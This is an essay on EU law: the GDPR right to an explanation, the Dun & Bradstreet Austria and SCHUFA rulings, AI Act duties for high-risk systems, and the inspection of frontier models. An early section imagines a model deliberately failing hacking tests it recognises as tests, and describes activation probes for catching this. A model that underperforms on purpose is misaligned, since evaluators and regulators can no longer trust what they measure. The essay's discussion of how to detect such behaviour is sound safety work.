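# Legal explanation duties and the safety inspection of AI models in European law

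## Two reasons to ask how an AI system works

People have different reasons for wanting to know how an AI system works. European Union law gives people a right to have certain automated decisions about them explained. It also obliges the companies that provide the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. Both sets of rules are hard to apply because modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and the engineers who train them can rarely say how a system arrives at its output.

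In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because it judged the customer's credit standing insufficient. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in such assessments. The customer wanted to know how the assessment had been made, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the facts.

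The other case is imaginary but typical. An evaluator is testing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, before the developer releases it. She gives it a set of problems that involve breaking into computer networks, and it fails most of them. The model may lack the skill, or it may be hiding the skill because something in the prompts marked them as a test. Either way she sees the same wrong answers, so she can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

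The customer asks about one past decision in order to contest it. The cause might be a wrong address or a debt paid long ago, and a short, plain answer would be enough to expose the mistake. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* justifies regulating AI partly on the grounds that, if nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it is hard to judge whether someone has lost a job or a benefit unfairly.

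The evaluator wants to know the model's general dispositions, including what it would do in situations that have not yet arisen, so that the developer or a regulator can prevent harm. She has no grievance and no special interest in any single answer, and she would learn little about the next thousand problems from an account of why the model failed problem 14. A description of the model's inner workings would be useless to the customer, who is not an engineer and is disputing a phone contract.

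Researchers have split along similar lines. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, trace one line of work to the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and a later one to "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" (They also describe an older tradition, which builds models simple enough to understand from the start.)

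### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability usually means that someone can give a person understandable reasons for a system's output. Interpretability usually means that a human, often an expert, can follow how the model itself works. Transparency, the broadest term, covers openness about a system in general, from telling people that a machine is involved to documenting the training data.

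Writers do not keep to these meanings. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act uses all three words interchangeably, and propose definitions. Their own paper is also inconsistent. In one passage, transparency covers every method by which an AI system conveys the meaning of its results to a user, but a later table defines it as the accessibility of a system's internal mechanisms to people without technical training. The paper also calls LIME, a common method for explaining single outputs, a technique of explainable AI in one place and an interpretability method in another.

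The paper quotes draft wording from 2021, but the final Act does not settle the vocabulary either. Its list of definitions, *Article 3*, originally had 68 entries in the European Commission's published version, none of which defined any of the three words. *Recital 27* comes closest to defining transparency. In the official text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, transparency includes "appropriate traceability and explainability", as well as telling people that they are dealing with a machine and informing them about their rights. The wording comes from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. According to PANELFIT, a European research project on law and ethics in information technology, explainability in those guidelines also covers the human decisions around a system, such as where to apply it.

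Technical usage is also unsettled. Sharkey and colleagues count LIME as interpretability without mentioning explainable AI, and they note that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in several senses, some of them inconsistent with each other.

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell a person, or an organisation that uses a system, how an automated output or decision came about. Safety interpretability is the study of a model's internals to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities, hidden aims or deceptive tendencies. The internals are the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) and its gradients (how much a result would change if one of those numbers changed). An examiner with white-box access may look at all of these. With black-box access, she may only send inputs and read outputs. The outputs can include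 a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, which may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

### Explaining an output, examining activations

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME is a good example. Given one person's credit application, the software makes many slightly altered copies, with a higher income in one and a missed payment fewer in another, and runs each through the scoring system. It then fits a simple formula to the results, of the form

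score ≈ w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments + …

and gives most influence to the copies closest to the real application. The weights are the explanation: if missed payments have the largest negative effect, they go to the top of the list of reasons. SHAP, a related method, divides the gap between this applicant's score and an average score among the inputs, according to how much each one moves the result when the software adds it to different combinations of the others. Similar trial runs can yield a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change: "with one missed payment fewer, you would have had the contract." None of this requires a look inside the system. The formula is only a stand-in, though, and holds at best for applications that resemble this one. Teodorescu and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", in which such tools lead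 researchers to believe that a biased model is unbiased.

A neural network turns input into output in a long series of steps, and at each step it computes a list of numbers, called activations. The evaluator can record these activations and train a probe on them, a small classifier that looks for a pattern. She might collect one set of prompts that the model answers correctly and another on which its instructions tell it to answer wrongly on purpose. For each prompt she records the activations *a* at one layer, and training finds weights *w* that make the sum *w · a* high for the deliberate errors and low for the correct answers. She then runs the hacking problems again and computes the same sum. A high value would suggest, but not prove, that the model handles them as it handles questions it gets wrong on purpose. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, probes detect correlations and need carefully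 chosen data, so this one may have learned to recognise only the wording of her instructions. A stronger test is to alter the activations and see whether the answers change.

### Two laws and the people they cover

The customer in Austria relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to organisations that handle personal data. The regulation places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and gives rights to the data subject, the person the data is about.

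The AI Act is newer and resembles the European rules on product safety. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The duties on makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly known as the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

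The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The European Commission's Q&A *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a company that develops a CV-screening tool (the provider) and a bank that uses it (the deployer). A bank that built the tool for itself would be both. The job applicant is the affected person, the individual about whom a decision is made with the help of an AI system. Article 3 does not define this last role, although the Act's provision on scope includes affected persons in the Union, as law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

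### Systems and models

The Act also distinguishes AI systems from AI models. According to *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a language model, and other companies can build the same model into a tutoring program or a tool for sorting job applications.

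The European Commission explains that an AI system is classified as high-risk because of its intended purpose. One group of high-risk systems consists of AI products that European law already regulates, such as medical software, and AI safety components in regulated products. The other consists of systems used in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services, which covers creditworthiness checks. The classification does not depend on technical sophistication, so a small AI program of no interest to safety researchers can be high-risk if a bank uses it to assess loan applicants.

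A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and its capabilities determine whether it falls under the stricter rules for systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the test is whether the model has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the field advances. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

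The European Commission mentions dangers of the kind a safety evaluator looks for, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The provider of a model in this class keeps its extra duties even if most customers use the model to plan holidays. If a company builds such a model into a credit-scoring tool, both regimes apply. The model's provider must deal with the systemic risks, while the provider and the deployer of the scoring tool have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

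### What binds and what does not

The rules on explanation and inspection are spread across texts with different legal force. The articles of a regulation are law. Under its closing formula, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, the AI Act is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so national parliaments do not have to pass it into national law.

The recitals, numbered paragraphs that precede the articles, give the legislators' reasons. Courts consult them to work out what an article is for, but recitals create no duties of their own, so a promise that appears only in a recital is weak. In *Case C-162/97*, the European Court of Justice held that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the provisions that follow it.

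The Court of Justice of the European Union settles what the articles mean. In the Austrian case, which arose from a customer's dispute over €10 a month, a national court sent it questions about the GDPR through a procedure called a reference for a preliminary ruling. The Court of Justice interprets the law in such a ruling, and the national court then decides the dispute and must follow that interpretation. Other courts throughout the EU must also follow it when a similar issue comes before them. Morten Broberg, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, adds that the obligation covers the reasoning as well as the formal answer.

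The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Transparency here means keeping documentation and passing it on, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that does not sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

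The effect of signing the Code is less clear. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But the European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital of the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so authorities need not assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Providers may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can consider it when judging their conduct. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on these models, including by demanding access to a model.

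Before the Code, European law dealt with opaque AI mostly by giving people explanations. The Code's safety chapter applies to the models that the evaluator worries about, but it moved policy from explaining decisions towards inspecting models only if someone now has a duty, or at least a right, to examine weights and activations for dangerous abilities and hidden aims. A provider may instead be able to satisfy the Code by testing its model from the outside and reporting the results.

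## The GDPR right to an explanation and the refused phone contract

The duty to explain automated decisions to the people they affect comes from a few provisions of the GDPR. Legislators adopted the regulation in 2016, and for almost nine years lawyers disagreed about whether those provisions created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main point in February 2025, in the case of CK, an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract.

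### The provisions

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in her case, reproduces the relevant GDPR text. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their finances, health or reliability.

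A company may fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) obliges it to offer safeguards. The person must at least be able to have a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not list an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

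Three further provisions, in nearly identical wording, require a controller to disclose that automated decision-making takes place and, "at least in those cases", to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, and Article 14(2)(g) when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Under both, the controller has to volunteer the information. Under Article 15(1)(h), it has to provide the information when the person asks for it.

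The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which lists the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are not binding, so much depended on whether the articles contained the same right.

### The dispute of 2017

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, then all at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in 2017 that the GDPR does not give people a right to have automated decisions explained. Their article, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. One describes how a system works in general, such as the criteria it uses and the categories it sorts people into. The other gives the reasons for a specific decision and the weight of each factor in that person's case. The article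 also separates explanations by timing, since before a decision exists a company can only describe the system.

They used these distinctions to examine the possible legal bases. Recital 71 clearly describes an explanation of a specific decision, but it is not binding. The drafting history also counted against the right, because the European Parliament had wanted an explanation among the safeguards in the article itself, and the final text left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide information around the time it obtains the data, when there is usually no decision to explain. A person can invoke Article 15 after a decision, but it repeats the wording of the other two and mentions "envisaged" consequences, which sounds like a forecast. They concluded that the GDPR contained a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general.

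The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They thought the Oxford authors had paid too little attention to the word "meaningful". The information has to be meaningful to a person who probably has no technical training, and useful at least for exercising her rights under Article 22. A general description that left her unable to contest the decision would not qualify. Selbst and Powles also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who understands how it works and knows what went in can work out why it produced a particular result.

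I think Selbst and Powles had the better argument about purpose, but no one could be sure in 2017. The textual argument on the other side was strong, and only the CJEU could give a binding answer.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt soon wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with the computer scientist Chris Russell. They argued that companies should explain their decisions to people with counterfactual explanations, even if the GDPR did not require it. They said such an explanation helps a person understand the decision, gives her grounds to contest it, and shows her what to change to get a better result next time.

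The method is a search. Call the real application *x*, an altered application *x′*, the system's score for it *f(x′)*, and the score the person needs *y′*. The software looks for the *x′* that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered application misses the needed score, and the software raises λ until the score is close enough. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered application is from the real one. To compute it, the software divides the change in each variable by how much that variable typically differs between people, and adds up the results. An extra €100 of income counts as a small change and an extra missed payment as a larger one. The search needs only the system's outputs, though it runs faster if gradients are available, so the company doesn't have to reveal how the system works.

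### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

A practical obstacle remained because the company that calculates a credit score is often not the company that refuses the customer. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that only the bank made decisions.

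The CJEU rejected that argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score whose calculation it did not know, and the agency would have had no duty to explain it. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects.

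SCHUFA settled who owes the explanation but not what it must contain. The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for SCHUFA, and then asked the Vienna court that had referred the case whether its questions still needed an answer. The Vienna court had noticed the gap and replied that they did.

### CK's five years in the Austrian courts

CK had first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her very little, saying that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting".

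In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had breached Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to give adequate reasons for withholding the information. The decision became final, but D&B sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to act. The City refused, saying D&B had already done enough, so she went to the Vienna Administrative Court.

The Vienna court now had to decide exactly what D&B must hand over, and it appointed an expert to advise it. The expert said D&B should disclose at least CK's data as D&B had processed them, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor in her case, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, if all ages from 30 to 39 count alike). The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after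 CK's, so that she could check its answers.

The court had good reason to want a check, because something in D&B's account did not match what had happened. The information D&B had sent CK showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

In February 2022 the court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked what information counts as meaningful, whether the information must be good enough to let a person contest the decision, and whether that person must be able to verify the information. It also asked what should happen when verification would expose trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austrian law could rule out access in such cases. The CJEU gave judgment on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the decision that CK was trying to enforce.

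### What the Court decided

The Court first compared the language versions of Article 15(1)(h), which are all equally authentic. "Meaningful" corresponds to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions and "relevant" in the Romanian, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It interpreted "logic" with the help of the Czech and Polish versions, whose terms translate as "procedure" and "principles".

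The Court then considered the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). People have a right to contest automated decisions, but they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for them. The Court therefore found that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. In support, it cited recital 71 and an observation from the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the independent advice the Court receives before ruling on such a case.

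The ruling resolves much of the 2017 dispute. The right exists, it covers the individual result as well as the system, and it comes from the provisions Selbst and Powles had relied on. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that a recital cannot create the right. The Court did not contradict this, because it used the recital to interpret a binding article.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The controller also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain, even though companies using modern machine learning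 could often say so sincerely.

The CJEU indicated that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use that term. The Court presented it as an option for the national court to consider, so companies have no guarantee that every counterfactual will be sufficient.

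### A worked example

Suppose a phone company scores applicants on three variables and accepts anyone with at least 500 points:

score = 410 + 8 × income − 60 × missed payments + 10 × years at address

The score measures monthly income in hundreds of euros and counts payments missed in the past two years. An applicant earns €1,800 a month, has two missed payments on file and moved into her flat a year ago. Her score is 410 + 144 − 120 + 10 = 444. The company's software automatically refuses her, and she asks why.

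Under the Court's test, the company could not just send her the formula, with its variables in symbols and without her values. The formula would be accurate, and a patient customer might make sense of it if it had only three variables. But a real score can have dozens, many of them transformed or combined, and then the formula would mean nothing to her.

The company could also write that it had given "equal weighting" to her income, payment history and time at her address. She would understand that at once, but it would be false, because one missed payment lowers her score as much as six years at the same address would raise it.

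A third letter might say, "We refused your application mainly because our records show two missed payments. With one, we would have accepted it." With one missed payment, her score would have been 504. Suppose she has missed only one payment, and the other entry belongs to a previous tenant with a similar name. From this letter, she would know what to dispute and that winning would change the outcome.

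Other counterfactuals are equally true. She would have reached exactly 500 with an income of €2,500, and 504 with seven years at her address. The table ranks the three using the distance measure from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, assuming that incomes typically differ between applicants by €600, missed payments by one and time at an address by four years.

| Change | New score | Distance |
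|---|---|---|
| One missed payment fewer | 504 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 |
| €700 more income a month | 500 | 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17 |
| Six more years at the address | 504 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.50 |

The missed payment ranks first by a small margin. If incomes typically differed by €800, the distance for income would fall to about 0.88 and the software would pick income instead. The company would then truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the contract if she had earned €700 more, and she would never learn of the wrong entry. A single counterfactual, even an accurate one, can therefore be no help to someone who wants to contest the decision. Given the purpose the Court assigned to the explanation, a company is safer reporting the effect of each important variable.

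### Does "actually applied" mean the model's real computation?

The judgment supports a demand for fidelity, but a more modest one than the words "actually applied" might suggest. Those words could be read as requiring an explanation to be faithful to what the model computes internally.

The strongest evidence is the Court's discussion of the mismatch in CK's case. If D&B had made a separate profile for the phone operator and never shown it to her, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data. D&B would also have to explain why the "actual" profile differed from the favourable result it had sent her, and what procedure and principles it had used to reach the actual one. A plausible explanation of some other calculation is not enough, so the "equal weighting" letter in the example fails, however clear it is.

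The Court of Justice of the European Union, however, expressly rejected a detailed description of all the steps as an explanation. The explanation must enable the person to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release adds "and how they have been used", which fits the ruling as a whole better than the judgment's narrower English wording. Under either wording, the explanation concerns the role of her data in the result, which someone could explain correctly without knowing what any layer of a neural network does.

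The difference matters in practice when a company uses post-hoc methods. The phone company might replace its formula with a neural network and explain refusals with a simpler stand-in model, as LIME does. Suppose the stand-in predicts that one missed payment fewer would have raised the applicant's score to 504, but the network gives the same altered application 490. The company has then told her something false about its own system, and it is hard to see how such an explanation could describe the principles "actually applied". It could have avoided the error by running the altered application through the network before sending the letter.

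So the duty plausibly requires an explanation to describe accurately how the system behaves in this person's case. The judgment does not require anyone to trace how the network produces that behaviour. Two networks with entirely different internals could give the same scores for every variation of her application, and the same letter would be correct for both.

The Court also did not give CK a right to verify the explanation herself. It pointed out that she can use the general right of access to check whether her data are correct. She would find it harder to test whether D&B's account of its procedure is true, because the evidence would include the formula and other people's scores. The Court provided a different way to handle such material.

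### Trade secrets go to a judge or an authority

D&B had resisted disclosure from the start by claiming a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is reasonably protected by its holder. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to a refusal to provide all information.

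Under the judgment, a company that believes the required information contains trade secrets or third parties' data must give that information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company can no longer withhold the information merely by claiming that it is a trade secret.

Austria's data protection law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot fix in advance the outcome of a balancing exercise that must be done case by case.

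A company can give counterfactuals without publishing its formula, which eases the conflict but does not remove it. If the phone company in the example reported exact scores, the applicant could subtract 444 from 504 and learn that a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points. With a few more answers, she could work out the whole formula. The company would reveal much less if it reported only acceptance or refusal.

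This procedure lets a public body examine the information behind an explanation, and the GDPR separately empowers supervisory authorities to obtain all the information they need for their tasks. An authority could use these powers to check a formula like D&B's, but it would be checking whether a company had treated one person lawfully. The procedure also starts only when someone asks for an explanation and the company objects to giving it.

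### Where the right stops

The right covers only the processing of personal data, so a company that is refused credit cannot rely on it for information about itself. It also depends on Article 22(1), which covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The phrase "at least in those cases" leaves room to argue that controllers owe information about other automated decisions too, but the Court confined its answer to decisions within Article 22(1) and was not asked whether being refused a €10 phone contract is significant enough.

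The requirement that a decision be solely automated is the easiest to exploit. A bank could have an employee approve each of the software's recommendations and then say that a human decided. Courts have been sceptical of such token involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated, because it found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. SCHUFA closes another loophole, because a scoring agency keeps its duties even when an outside lender relies heavily on its score. Still, if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes departs from it, the decision falls outside Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap for high-risk AI systems.

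The right also depends on people using it. CK's case took a complaint, a final judgment, an enforcement action and a reference to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and the 2025 ruling still left the Vienna court to determine what D&B must tell her. Supervisory authorities can act faster. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit standing. The company had not adequately explained the decisions when the customers asked for reasons.

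### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part on AI became the AI Omnibus of July 2026, but the part that would amend the GDPR, including Article 22, is still under negotiation.

The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to state that automated decisions are allowed where one of the conditions applies, replacing the right not to be subject to them. The new text would also make the contract exception easier to use, because automation could count as "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. At present, a company may struggle to argue this.

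EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that this would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. The member states were not keen on the redesign either. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text circulating in the Council, which represents the national governments, because it appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the country then chairing the negotiations, confirmed that the compromise kept the prohibition. The compromise also kept the easier contract exception in a recital.

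The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains the same recital. Under it, a company could automate a contract decision even if a human could make it, but should choose the least intrusive automated method where several work equally well. If that wording became law, companies could automate more decisions, and more people would presumably be entitled to explanations. The draft does not amend Article 15(1)(h), the basis of CK's right.

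A less noticeable change could matter more to people in her position. Because the right to an explanation is part of the right of access, any limit on access requests also limits explanations. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might argue that this covers an employee seeking evidence for a pay dispute. The Council's June draft replaces that phrase with a requirement that the controller show abusive intention. Its examples include a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

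According to a European Trade Union Institute study covered in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments to the parts of the Omnibus on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In mid-November 2026 the change to Article 22 was still a proposal, and the 2016 wording still applied.

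## The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems begin when the provider designs the system, whereas CK asked for an explanation after a company had already refused her. The rules require the provider to inform the deployer, and the deployer to inform the affected person. The AI Omnibus postponed most of these rules until at least December 2027.

### What the provider tells the deployer

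Under Article 13, providers must make the operation of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to understand what its output means and to make proper use of it. If an employer's software gives a job applicant 72 points, the employer has to be able to find out what the score measures and when it is unreliable.

The system must come with instructions for use that deployers can understand. In the amended text of the Act, as consolidated by Osborne Clarke, the instructions must contain at least:

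- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in testing, and any circumstances that could affect them
- foreseeable uses, including misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, the system's technical capacity to provide information that helps explain its output
- when appropriate, its performance for particular people or groups
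- when appropriate, specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training and testing data
- where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output
- any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting outputs
- the computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance
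- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs

Because of the qualifiers, the provider of a system that has no function for explaining its outputs might argue that the instructions need not mention one. The provider could then satisfy the list but still fail the general standard, because a deployer who receives only a number may be unable to interpret it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

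Article 14 covers human oversight of a system while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. These measures must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

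Suppose recruitment software ranks an experienced nurse with a foreign diploma last for a nursing job. The recruiter needs to know that the software handles foreign diplomas badly, and she needs the authority to put the nurse back on the list. Neither requires her to know how a neural network represents diplomas. The provider could discover the weakness by running the software on foreign CVs.

The strictest oversight rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

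### What the deployer tells the person

Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems (those in the eight sensitive areas) that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system's use. The notice does not have to include anything else. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. For law enforcement, the EU's separate data protection rules for police apply.

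The notice matters because people get an explanation under Article 86 only if they ask for one. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to ask what part it played.

### Article 86, phrase by phrase

Article 86 entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". Legislators added the article late in the drafting, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring.

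The right covers decisions that the deployer took "on the basis of the output" of the system. This is its main improvement over the GDPR, whose provision on automated decisions covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted the GDPR right would be effective, partly because many decisions fall outside it. If a bank employee reads the software's recommendation, looks at the applicant's payslips and then refuses the loan, the applicant can still invoke Article 86. According to draft guidelines that the European Commission published in 2026, human involvement also does not change whether the system is classified as high-risk.

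It is less clear how much the output must have influenced the decision. Recital 171 refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the output, which might exclude a case in which the employee gave the recommendation little weight. The article does not include the word "mainly", but a court could use the recital to interpret the article's vaguer phrase.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, with an impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights that "they consider" adverse. The affected person therefore judges whether the impact was adverse, although the deployer can still dispute that the effect was significant. The GDPR has no such harm condition, so a customer who was happy with an automated decision could use the GDPR, but not Article 86, to ask how it was made.

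The right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't cover every high-risk system. It excludes those in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A household can't use the article to ask why such a component cut off power to its street. The exclusion may exist because these systems seldom make decisions about individuals. Article 86 also excludes AI in regulated products unless Annex III lists the system too, so a patient generally has no Article 86 right concerning a diagnostic device.

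Article 6(3) also allows a provider to classify its Annex III system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and only performs, for example, a narrow procedural or preparatory task. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, cites the draft guidelines' example of software that organises information from CVs into a searchable database. Because the provider makes this assessment itself, its classification can determine whether an applicant has a right against a different company. An authority can overrule the provider, and the exemption is not available for systems that profile people, which include most credit scoring systems.

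EU or national law can also restrict the right in Article 86, and under paragraph 3 the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Because the Court of Justice has found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, Article 86 adds little for solely automated decisions and matters mainly where a human took part. Even then, other laws can take precedence, such as the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which entitles borrowers to an explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their data.

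Article 86 goes further than the GDPR on the human side of a decision, because the deployer has to explain how the system fitted into the whole procedure. It may require less explanation of the system itself, because it does not mention the logic involved, which the GDPR expressly covers. Suppose a bank writes, "Our software gave you 444 points, we require 500, and an employee confirmed the refusal." The bank has stated the system's role and, arguably, the main elements of the decision. But the applicant has nothing to dispute, because the bank has not told her that two missed payments lowered her score.

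Recital 171 supports a more demanding reading, because it describes the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights. The Court also interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR in light of a person's need to contest the decision. If it takes the same approach to the AI Act, the bank will have to mention the missed payments.

### The bank owes the explanation, but the provider has the knowledge

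The bank can mention the missed payments only if it knows about their effect. If it bought the software, it knows what the instructions contain and what it can observe. The provider has the design documents, the test results and the model, but Article 86 gives the applicant no claim against the provider.

Article 13 should close this gap, but it doesn't clearly cover Article 86. It requires providers to make their systems transparent enough to help them and their deployers meet the duties in Section 3 of the high-risk chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, among the remedies. A provider could therefore argue that it gave the bank enough information to supervise the system and never promised enough to explain individual refusals. A court might well reject that argument, since interpreting an output and explaining it overlap. A careful bank would settle the matter in the purchase contract.

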